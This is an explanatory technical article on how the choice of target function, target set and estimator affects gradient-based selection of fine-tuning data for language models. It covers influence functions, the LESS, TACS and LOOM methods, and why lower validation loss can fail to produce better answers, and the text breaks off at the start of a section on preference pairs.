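# Choosing the target function when selecting data to fine-tune a language model

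## What a target function is and how it decides which examples are kept

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses the model should give. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, to teach a specialised task, or to change how a model behaves. Existing collections contain hundreds of thousands of prompt-response pairs, but their usefulness for any one purpose varies widely, so developers have to choose which pairs to train on.

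A common way to select fine-tuning data is to estimate how much training on each available example would change some measured property of the model, called the target function, and then keep the examples with the best estimates. The target function is usually the validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on held-out reference responses. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes scoring examples by their influence on a validation set as a widely used strategy. A developer who cares more about refusals, private data or the worst-served users can choose a different target function.

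### Loss, gradient, pool and budget

Take one training example $z$, made of a prompt $s$ and a response $c$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns each token of the response a probability, given everything that came before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L(z,\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(c_t \mid s, c_{<t})$$

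$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for its selection method and counts only the tokens of the response. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives every token of the reference response a probability of 0.9, and about 0.7 if it gives each one a probability of 0.5.

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ has one slope for each parameter in $\theta$, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An example's gradient therefore describes how training on that example would change the model, regardless of what the text looks like, which is why gradient-based selection uses gradients to choose examples.

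The candidate pool is the set of examples the developer can choose from, and the selection budget is the number or share of them that can be kept. Xia and colleagues had a pool of roughly 270,000 examples and kept 5% of it, about 13,500. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning collection called Tulu 3 and removed the worst 20%, a budget of 80%. Both count as data selection, though choosing a small set of the best examples is a rather different task from removing the worst ones. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, complain that budgets vary widely between papers, which is one reason published results are hard to compare.

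### Function, set and estimator

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines data selection as a function that takes a raw dataset and an objective and returns a smaller or cleaner dataset, chosen so that a model trained on it does as well as possible on the objective. In the methods it describes, a utility function scores each data point, and a selection mechanism uses the scores to build the dataset. Because the objective is a property of a trained model, a method needs some way to relate it to the utility of a single example.

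A developer has to make three separate choices. The target function $F(\theta)$ is a number computed from the model, which the selected data should lower or raise. The target set is the examples used to compute that number, such as held-out exam questions. The estimator is the method for predicting how training on a given candidate would change $F$. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps these separate in its notation. It defines the behaviour of interest as any differentiable function of the model's weights, and gives the summed loss on a test set as one example.

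People run them together because the phrase "validation loss" fixes the function and the set in one breath. They do come apart, though:

- Xia and colleagues compute the loss on a handful of correct answers to benchmark questions, and Reddy and colleagues compute it on unsafe responses. The function is the same and the set is different, and what one would like to happen to the number is the opposite.
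- Kowal and colleagues keep a test input but replace the loss on it with the strength of a chosen direction in the model's internal activations, for instance one that tracks "evil" behaviour. Here the function has changed.
- Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, hold the target steady and run three different estimators on it.

The distinction matters most when selected data gives poor results, because any of the three could be at fault. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimators directly. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the model learned it from those sentences, and then checked whether the top-scored examples contained it. The top-scored examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. How often they did depended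 on the phenomenon, the size of the model and the estimator. Those models were trained from scratch, so the numbers do not transfer to fine-tuning. Still, a poor result is weak evidence against a target function until someone has ruled out the estimator as the cause.

### What one training step does to the target

The simplest estimator needs only a little calculus. Suppose the model has parameters $\theta$ and takes one plain gradient step on example $z$:

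$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion (treating $F$ as a straight line near $\theta$) gives the new value of the target:

$$F(\theta') \approx F(\theta) + \langle \nabla F(\theta),\, \theta' - \theta\rangle$$

Substitute the step into the expansion:

$$F(\theta') - F(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla F(\theta),\, \nabla L(z,\theta)\rangle$$

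The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in broadly similar directions, the inner product is positive and training on the example lowers $F$. If they point in broadly opposite directions, it is negative and $F$ rises. If they are nearly perpendicular, it is close to zero and $F$ barely changes.

Changing the target can change which example is kept. Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01, and the target $F$ has gradient (2, −1). Example A has loss gradient (1, 0), whose inner product with the gradient of $F$ is 2, so training on A lowers $F$ by 0.02. Example B has loss gradient (0, 3), which gives an inner product of −3, so training on B raises $F$ by 0.03. With a budget of one example, A is kept. If only the target changes, to a function $G$ with gradient (−1, 1), the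 inner products become −1 for A and 3 for B, and B is kept instead.

In the derivation, $L$ has to be the training loss because the update step comes from it, but $F$ only has to have a gradient. $F$ doesn't have to be a loss or involve held-out questions. Some properties that developers care about, such as a judge's verdict on a written answer, have no gradient of their own, so they need a substitute that does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sample answers from the model, have another model grade them, and use the grades to weight the gradients of the answers. The rest of the calculation is the same.

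The idea comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Its method, TracIn, tracks how the loss on a test point changes each time training uses a given example. In practice, it multiplies the inner product at each of several saved checkpoints by the learning rate at that point, then adds up the results. Xia and colleagues used this diagnostic method to choose data and adapted it to Adam, the optimiser that most fine-tuning uses instead of the plain step above.

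A weakness of the formula is that it scores examples one at a time, although selection keeps thousands of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, review evidence that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. They also report that summed estimates from influence functions, a close relative of the first-order score, still rank groups in about the right order, and selection depends mostly on that order.

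### What the Hessian adds

The one-step score describes a nudge from wherever the model happens to be. Statisticians had long asked something more ambitious: if a model trained to its optimum had given example $z$ slightly more weight, where would the optimum have ended up? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the answer to modern machine learning. For a general target $F$ it reads

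$$\mathcal{I}_F(z) = -\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Koh and Liang wrote it for the loss on a test point. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give it for any measurable quantity computed from the parameters, and mention validation loss as one case.

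The Hessian records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. An example has little influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction where the loss curves sharply, because moving far in that direction would substantially raise the loss on the rest of the data. Its influence is larger if the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

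Leaving out the Hessian can change whether an example appears to help or hurt, not just by how much. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. With the Hessian included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. These were odd-looking images that lowered the model's confidence on the test image.

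Nobody computes the exact formula for a large model, because with seven billion parameters that would mean inverting a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. The usual fix is to replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant to its diagonal, called damping, so that an inverse exists. Grosse and colleagues did this with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices. This let them work with models of 52 billion parameters.

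Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that, after the repair, the estimate is closer to the effect of some further training near the current parameters than to the effect of retraining from scratch without the example. This is a real loss for anyone who wants to explain a finished model, but it seems a smaller one for someone about to fine-tune from the current parameters anyway.

The other option is to set $H$ to the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. This leaves the inner product from the one-step derivation, up to a constant. Reddy and colleagues do this because they only need to rank examples, not predict how much the loss will change. That reason is insufficient, because the inverse Hessian can change the ranking. Suppose the curvature is 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along the other, and the target gradient is (1, 1). On the plain inner product, an example with gradient (1, 0) scores 1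 and an example with gradient (0, 0.2) scores 0.2. With the inverse Hessian included, their scores become 0.1 and 2, which reverses their order.

The evidence from fine-tuning is fairly reassuring about how often this happens in practice. Paulo and colleagues removed the most or least influential fifth of three sets of bad-advice examples and retrained a seven-billion-parameter model each time. EK-FAC did only slightly better than plain gradient similarity.

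### Making the gradients small enough to compare

Even without the Hessian, storing a gradient for each of a million examples would take too much memory, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Nearly every method uses three techniques, the last two only to save memory and time.

*Cosine similarity* divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so only the angle between them matters. Xia and colleagues needed it because an example's gradient is averaged over the tokens of its response, and this average tends to shrink as responses get longer. The raw inner product therefore favoured short examples, and models trained on the examples it selected did markedly worse. Unlike the raw inner product, however, cosine similarity does not estimate how far $F$ will move.

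*LoRA adapters* are small trainable matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Each gradient then covers only the adapters, so for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model it has less than 2% as many entries as a full gradient.

*Random projection* multiplies a gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter list. The score needs only the inner products between gradients, and those between the short lists are close to the originals. Xia and colleagues reduced each example's gradient to 8,192 numbers at each checkpoint.

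Another way to reduce computation is to score the examples with a smaller model than the one being fine-tuned. The model that computes the scores is called the scoring model. Using a smaller one adds a risk, because the same example may affect the two models differently.

### Which sign means keep

Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang report the change in loss when an example gets more weight, so a helpful example has a negative influence. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign from the formula, so a helpful example has a positive influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd call an influence positive when it improves the quality measure, whether that means raising or lowering it. They call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents.

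The influence score is least confusing when defined without the minus sign, as $\langle \nabla F, \nabla L(z)\rangle$ or its curvature-corrected version. Training on an example then lowers $F$ if its score is positive and raises $F$ if its score is negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise states that a positive dot product indicates a lower test loss after the update.

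Whether to keep an example depends on both the sign of its score and what $F$ measures. A positive score is a reason to keep the example when $F$ is the loss on correct answers. If $F$ is instead the loss on unsafe responses, a positive score means that the example makes those responses more likely, so the developer should discard it. A sign error would therefore select the examples that the developer was trying to exclude.

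Changing the target takes little computation compared with the rest of the work. Xia and colleagues store the compressed gradients of the whole pool once and reuse them for each new task, because a new target replaces only one side of the inner product. Suppose a developer changes only $F$ and keeps the same pool, budget, scoring model, estimator and training recipe. If the new target's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the old one, the developer keeps mostly the same examples and the choice of target matters little; otherwise, the developer trains on different data. Which of these happens when the target is safety, privacy or the worst-served group of users, and does the trained model then change as the developer wanted?

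## Selecting examples that lower validation loss

Researchers have tested validation loss far more than any other target function for selecting fine-tuning data. They use it to find either a small set that represents the whole pool or the few examples relevant to one task, as Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* explains. The calculation is much the same in both cases, and the main difference is what goes into the target set.

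### A general target: half of a chat dataset

UltraChat is a large collection of chat conversations, most of them on everyday requests. *In2Core* (2024) describes a selection experiment with 50,000 of its conversations as the candidate pool and another 250, drawn at random, as the target set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the whole pool. This becomes the scoring model.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each of the 250 target conversations and average them into one target gradient.
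3. Score every pool conversation against that average with DataInf, a cheap approximation to the inverse-Hessian formula for models with LoRA adapters.
4. Keep the 25,000 conversations with the best scores and fine-tune a fresh base model on them.

The first step requires a full training run, so the procedure saves no compute the first time unless the scoring model is smaller than the final one or already exists. *In2Core* scored examples with the two-billion-parameter Gemma model and then trained the seven-billion-parameter Mistral. This one pairing does not settle whether scores carry over between models in general.

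The selected half gave lower perplexity than a random half, the worst-scoring half or the half with scores nearest zero. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The paper is inconsistent about how the selected half compares with the full 50,000 examples. According to the main text, it gave lower perplexity than the full set, but the caption of the results figure says it beat every group except the full set. The abstract claims only "similar performance", which is probably the safest reading.

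There are two more reasons for caution. The perplexity figures come from the same 250 conversations that guided the selection, which favours the selected half. And with Gemma as the scoring model, more than half of the pool had scores on the helpful side, so a cut at 25,000 also discards some conversations with helpful scores.

A separate test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Gemma scored 0.30 after training on the selected half and 0.32 after training on everything. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25, so training on only half the data could not have lowered the score much.

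### A specific target: the LESS procedure

Xia and colleagues built LESS for developers who have a handful of examples of the ability they want and a large, mixed pool of training data. Their own pool combined four public collections and contained no obvious training data for the three target benchmarks: MMLU, TyDiQA (finding the answer to a question in a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks).

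An example's influence depends on the state of the model during training, which in turn depends on which examples the developer selects. The developer therefore can't calculate influence directly before selecting the data. Xia and colleagues start with a warm-up, in which they fine-tune a copy of the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, or passes through that subset, and save a checkpoint after each one. They use these four checkpoints in place of checkpoints from the eventual training run.

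The warm-up also supplies what the optimiser needs. Adam does not step along the raw gradient. It keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves each parameter in proportion to

$$\Gamma(z,\theta) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

where $m$ and $v$ already include the gradient of example $z$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore moves less than its raw gradient would suggest. LESS puts $\Gamma$ in place of the training example's gradient and leaves the target's gradient as it is.

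Next, LESS compresses both vectors by random projection and compares them by cosine similarity. The target set falls into subtasks, such as the subjects of MMLU or the languages of TyDiQA, and each subtask $j$ gets its own target $F_j$, the average loss on its few examples. The final score is

$$s(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\!\big(\nabla F_j(\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. An example needs to help only one subtask to score well. The developer ranks the pool by $s(z)$, keeps the top 5% and trains the final model on it.

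Computing the gradients of the whole pool took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and the compressed gradients filled 17.7 GB. Ranking the pool for a new task then took less than a minute.

The table shows scores out of 100 before fine-tuning and after training on a random 5% of the pool, the 5% selected by LESS, and the whole pool.

| Benchmark | Model | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
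|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| TyDiQA | Llama 2 7B | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| TyDiQA | Llama 2 13B | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| TyDiQA | Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| BBH | Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| BBH | Llama 2 13B | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
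| BBH | Mistral 7B | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the whole pool in five. On MMLU, however, the two stronger models scored highest without fine-tuning, so the selected data only lowered their scores less than a random sample did.

LESS depends most on its warm-up. With Llama 2 7B, LESS averaged 49.3 over the three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random selection. Its average fell to 46.2 without the warm-up and to 47.8 with one checkpoint instead of four. The Adam adjustment contributed less. In a version with a longer warm-up on the entire pool, LESS scored 50.5 with the adjustment and 49.7 with plain gradients. Cutting the projection from 8,192 numbers to 1,024 lowered the average by a little over a point.

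The right budget also depends on the pool. Xia and colleagues later used LESS to select data for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained on the selected 5% scored 21.0, compared with 30.5 for the model trained on the whole pool. Their explanation is that the pool already contained many worked problems of this kind, so a 5% budget left out most of the useful ones.

### How the target set decides priorities

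Even when the target function is plain validation loss, the choice of target set determines how much errors on each topic count. In the UltraChat experiment, the 250 target conversations were a random sample, so a topic that makes up a tenth of UltraChat gets about a tenth of the weight, though nobody decided that this was the right amount.

Averaging can hide a conflict between target conversations. Suppose 225 of the 250 target conversations have gradient (1, 0) and the other 25, all on one rare topic, have gradient (−1, 2). The average is (0.8, 0.2). A candidate with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a candidate with gradient (0, 1) scores 0.2, so the average favors the first. But the first candidate's inner product with each of the 25 rare conversations is −1, so training on it makes the model worse at them. Training on the second would make the model better at those 25 without affecting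 its performance on the other 225.

Something similar may explain the MMLU result in *In2Core*. The model trained on all the data and the model trained on the selected half differed by only 0.02 in overall score, but by 10 to 25% in some subjects. The model trained on all the data did better in formal logic and elementary mathematics, and the other did better in logical fallacies, so the two would not be equivalent for a developer who cared about mathematics.

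One remedy is to look at each target item separately. *In2Core* also reverses the calculation by averaging the gradients of the training set and scoring that average against each target conversation. The conversations that the training data appeared to help more tended to have lower perplexity (correlation 0.56). Similarity in meaning between a conversation and the training set had almost no relationship with perplexity (−0.09). Once the gradients exist, this method takes little extra compute, and it shows which requests the selected data does little to help.

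LESS instead scores each candidate by the subtask it helps most, so all 57 subjects of MMLU count equally, whatever their share of real use. In the example above, if the rare topic were its own subtask and the scores were plain inner products, the second candidate would score 2 and the first would score 1, reversing their order. However, because the rule ignores every subtask except the best one, the harm the first candidate does to the rare topic would not lower its score.

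Giving every subtask a target also doesn't guarantee it a share of the selected data. All candidates are ranked in a single list, so if one subtask closely resembles much of the pool, its matches can fill most of the selection. Greedy round-robin prevents this by going through the target examples in turn and picking the nearest remaining candidate to each, until enough have been selected.

A target example also has several features, such as its language and its task, and the developer does not choose which of them the gradient reflects. For TyDiQA, LESS had one Bengali question to represent that language. Methods that compare words or the model's internal representations chose Bengali text from unrelated tasks, such as hate speech detection. LESS chose an English example that requires answering a question from a passage. Xia and colleagues count this as a success, and it is sensible if the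 developer wants the model to answer questions. It would be less welcome to a developer who had included the question to improve the model's Bengali.

Very small target sets can guide selection even though they are nearly useless as training data. MMLU had 285 target examples, BBH had 69 and TyDiQA had nine. Training Mistral directly on the nine TyDiQA examples lowered its score from 49.6 to 45.4, whereas training on data that LESS selected using the same nine raised it to 60.3. However, every quirk of those nine examples affects the selection of about 13,500 others.

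### Scoring the pool by training on the target set

Newer methods avoid most of the cost of LESS by using a symmetry in the score. The inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so for a small step

$$F(\theta) - F\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L(z,\theta)\big) \;\approx\; \eta\,\langle \nabla F, \nabla L(z)\rangle \;\approx\; L(z,\theta) - L\big(z,\,\theta - \eta\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

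The left side is how much the target falls after a step on example $z$, so computing it for the whole pool requires a separate step for every example. The right side is how much the loss on $z$ falls after a step on the target. Computing it for the whole pool requires only one step on the target set, after which we can measure how much the loss on each pool example fell without computing any more gradients.

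Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, turned this into a method. They fine-tune a model on 4,096 random pool examples for four epochs. After each epoch, they train a copy for one more epoch on 1,024 target examples at a tenth of the learning rate, and record how this changes the loss on each remaining pool example. Short examples tend to get extreme scores here too, so they sort the pool into ten groups by length and take the same number from each. In their main tests, they select only half of the examples by best score and the other half at random, for variety.

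With Llama 3 8B and a budget of 8,192 examples, the method gave lower average test loss over ten runs than LESS in four of five set-ups. Jain and colleagues measured only loss in these tests, not the quality of the answers. They also had 1,024 target examples, many more than the nine that LESS used for TyDiQA. A developer with a rare requirement may not have 1,024 examples of it.

The choice of warm-up examples can change which data LESS selects, which is a more awkward problem than the compute the warm-up takes. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) ran LESS six times with the same pool, target set and scoring rule, changing only the warm-up examples. The top 500 examples from any two runs overlapped by between 7% and 67%, with a median of 42%. Models trained on the different selections scored from 57.35 to 62.57 on TyDiQA. That spread is wider than the largest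 gain of LESS over random selection in the table above, although the experiments used different set-ups, so the figures are not directly comparable. A developer who changes the target and gets different top-ranked examples therefore has to rule out the warm-up as the cause.

Their own method, TACS, drops the pool from the warm-up altogether. It fine-tunes a small LoRA adapter on the target set alone and saves the model after the first pass ($\theta_1$) and at the end ($\theta_T$). The score of a pool example is the share of its loss that disappears in between:

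$$s(z) = \frac{L(z,\theta_1) - L(z,\theta_T)}{L(z,\theta_1)}$$

The count starts after the first pass because early training often teaches little more than format. A model trained too much on a tiny target set would memorise it, so Yang and colleagues split the target set to choose the learning rate and the number of passes. They look for settings where learning from one part moves the model in the same direction as learning from the other, and more so than towards instruction-following in general.

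Averaged over four separate data pools, Llama 3.2 3B scored 60.9 on TyDiQA when fine-tuned on examples selected by TACS, compared with 59.7 for LESS, 57.5 for ToV, 48.1 for random selection and 42.0 without fine-tuning. On MMLU and BBH, the averages for all of these selection methods were slightly below that of the model without fine-tuning. The experiment therefore showed a clear benefit only on TyDiQA, the one benchmark of the three where the base model was weak.

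TACS needed 58 hours of computing to score four pools for three targets, LESS needed 187 and ToV needed 125. But LESS does nearly all its computing once per pool, so it can take fewer hours than TACS when a developer tries many targets on the same pool. By Yang and colleagues' formulas, LESS takes about 46 hours for one pool plus 0.15 hours for each target, and TACS takes about 7 hours for each target. The total for LESS is therefore lower when there are seven or more targets.

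### Selecting within each training batch

Some methods need no separate target set and select examples during training. The developer draws a batch of candidates, computes their gradients and updates the model on only part of the batch. A natural rule is to keep the examples that together best reproduce the batch's average gradient. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule favours examples with large gradients, which are often odd or mislabelled. Each example is part of the average it has to match, so its score includes its similarity to itself, which equals the squared length of its own gradient. At best, such a rule reproduces the full batch, including its noise.

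Their correction, LOOM, leaves each example out of its own target. In a batch of $B$ candidates with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_B$, example $j$ gets the alignment

$$c_j = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i \neq j}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

which averages its agreement with all the others. (LOOM computes the inner products after rescaling the gradients for Adam.) It then picks a weighted subset that combines high agreement with little redundancy. Keeping 64 of every 128 candidates, Chen and colleagues raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B over four tasks from 54.2 with full batches to 56.5. Two methods that do use a held-out set reached 54.6 and 54.9. LOOM added 5.4% to the time of each training step.

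LOOM's target is the average direction of the training data itself. This suits a developer who trusts the pool and wants to filter out noise. But the developer can't use it to select for something the pool under-represents, and it can't easily distinguish an example that is unusual because it serves a rare need from one that is wrong.

Some evidence also casts doubt on older methods that select examples without a target set. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five scores that favour examples that are difficult for the model, using three question-answering datasets and two models of seven and eight billion parameters. Random selection was often as good or better. The paper also grouped the training examples into clusters and compared each selection's distribution across them with the full set's. Accuracy tended to be lower when the two differed more, with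 correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Random samples tend to match the full set's distribution, which helps to explain why they are hard to beat.

### What a controlled comparison found

Published methods usually differ in several ways, so it is rarely clear which difference produced a better score. In February 2026, Nayak and colleagues separated how a method represents examples from how it selects from the pool once it can measure distances between examples. They compared LESS gradients with two representations that take less compute, one from the model's own hidden states (RDS+) and one from a ready-made sentence encoder. The main tests used Llama 2 7B, the Tulu V2 pool and five target tasks.

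In the most telling experiment, they sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the target set, trained a separate model on 500 examples from each band and measured its validation loss. With LESS gradients, the loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest on all five tasks. With the other two representations, the relationship was weak or inconsistent, and on some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss. This is good evidence that gradient scores identify examples that lower validation loss, as the derivation predicts. The LESS pattern also held on other models and on a second pool, Dolci Instruct.

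Nayak and colleagues tested budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples and found that the gains over random selection were clearest when the budget was small. A pool contains a limited number of examples close to the target, so a larger selection has to include examples that are less close. They also derive an upper limit on the advantage over random selection, part of which shrinks as the budget grows. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have, but the measured gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also shrank.

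The rule for picking examples also mattered. With LESS gradients, round-robin worked best at small budgets. At larger budgets, rules based on optimal transport worked better. They spread the selection so that its overall distribution resembles that of the target set. The rule that Nayak and colleagues take from LESS, under which a candidate needs only one close match in the target set, did worst on three of the five tasks. They suspect that it selects close matches for some target examples and too few for the rest.

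No selection method worked in every setting. With Dolci Instruct as the pool, the two representations that need less compute than LESS matched or beat it on task scores, and no picking rule was consistently ahead. In some settings, even the strongest methods did not improve on the model without fine-tuning. Lower validation loss also did not reliably lead to better task scores. With Tulu V2, training on the nearest band by sentence encoder gave better scores than training on the nearest band by LESS gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher validation loss.

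## When lower loss does not mean better answers

Validation loss can mislead even a developer who only wants a more useful model. It measures how well the model predicts the wording of one reference response, without having the model write its own answer. A model that would have written "The capital is Canberra" may have a high loss on the reference "Canberra is the capital", even though its answer is just as good.

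Loss is also an average over tokens, so a mistake that ruins an answer can raise it very little. Suppose the reference solution to a maths problem has 100 tokens and the last one is the result. Before fine-tuning, the model gives the result a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 99 tokens 0.80. Afterwards it gives the result 0.1 and the others 0.82. The change in the last token adds 0.022 to the average loss, and the change in the other 99 subtracts 0.024. Validation loss falls even though the model now usually gets the problem wrong.

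### A test on checkpoints

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, measured how far loss and judged quality can diverge. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 15 epochs on 4,000 examples written by GPT-4 and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They computed each checkpoint's loss on 100 held-out examples. They also had each checkpoint answer the prompts from those examples, and a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. They ran all the checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2.0 as well, which makes the same kind of comparison on 805 prompts. The win rates below are length-controlled, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

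| Epoch | Held-out loss | Held-out win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5 | 28.8 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

The checkpoint with the lowest loss, from epoch 2, won 16.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The checkpoint with the best held-out win rate, from epoch 11, won 29.77%, although its loss was nearly twice as high. The loss probably rose because repeated passes over the data made the model much more confident in its own wording. A reference answer worded differently then gets a very low probability, which raises the loss but doesn't affect the judge's choice.

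This experiment compared checkpoints from a single training run rather than choosing among training examples, and it used the same judge to pick the checkpoint and to grade it. Still, between epochs 2 and 11, the training updates together raised the win rate by 13 points while also raising the validation loss. Accurate influence scores for that loss would therefore have been negative on average over this stretch, even though the win rate rose.

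### Validation accuracy as a reward

The most direct replacement for loss is to train a model on a candidate selection and count how many validation questions it gets right. There are far too many possible selections to try them all. Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, therefore grouped the pool into clusters of similar examples, usually 64, and selected whole clusters. A small scoring model trains on a sample from the selected clusters $S$, and a search procedure uses the resulting reward to decide which clusters to try next. They compared three rewards:

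$$R_{\text{acc}}(S) = \text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(S), \qquad R_{\text{val}}(S) = f\big(L_{\text{val}}(S)\big), \qquad R_{\text{train}}(S) = f\big(L_{\text{train}}(S)\big)$$

with $f(x) = 5 - 2\ln(2x)$, which turns a lower loss into a higher reward. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on validation examples and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the selected examples themselves.

The comparison used one dataset, Google Play reviews with five sentiment labels, and a final model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on a sixteenth of the data. In the best of six set-ups, the final model scored 68.4% with the accuracy reward, 65.6% with validation loss and 64.4% with training loss. Training on the whole dataset gave 68.1%. The accuracy reward led to higher scores than validation loss in all six set-ups, by 0.1 to 15.2 points, but lower scores than training loss in two.

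Loss also keeps falling when a model becomes more confident about reviews it already labels correctly, which doesn't change accuracy. This can create a gap between loss and accuracy even though a sentiment label has no alternative wording.

Jha and colleagues still recommend validation loss and used it for their main experiments. Getting a useful accuracy figure took far longer because they had to retrain the scoring model for many steps for each selection they tried.

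### Grades that have no gradient

Gradient-based selection avoids this retraining, but it needs a target with a useful gradient. Accuracy and the share of programs that pass their tests don't have one, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves both unchanged. Policy gradients, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, solve this by averaging the grade over all the answers the model might give, with each answer weighted by its probability. This average changes smoothly with the parameters because the probabilities do, while each answer's grade stays fixed.

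Let $R(q,y)$ be the grade of answer $y$ to prompt $q$, and let $\ell(q,y,\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid q)$ be the ordinary loss on that answer, summed over its tokens. Take the negative of the average grade as the target, so that lowering $F$ raises the grade:

$$F(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,y)\big], \qquad \nabla F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,y)\,\nabla \ell(q,y,\theta)\big]$$

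The developer samples a few answers from the model, grades them, and averages their loss gradients using the grades as weights, as Paulo and colleagues did for bad advice. These answers replace the reference response.

Subtracting the average grade from each weight makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose the model writes eight programs for one task and two pass the tests. The average grade is 0.25, so each passing program gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the task contributes nothing to the target. So the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, whereas a reference response gives a gradient even for a task the model has never solved.

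Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, use policy gradients to select fine-tuning data. They report better results than methods that select by loss, and often better than training on the full dataset. Their method doesn't need reference responses if the grader can work without them, as a reward model (trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer) can. *GradAlign* (2026) uses gradient alignment to choose data for reinforcement learning itself.

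### Pairs of better and worse answers

For open-ended requests, a judge may find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give each one a grade. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training method that turns such pairs into a loss. For a prompt $q$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, the target is

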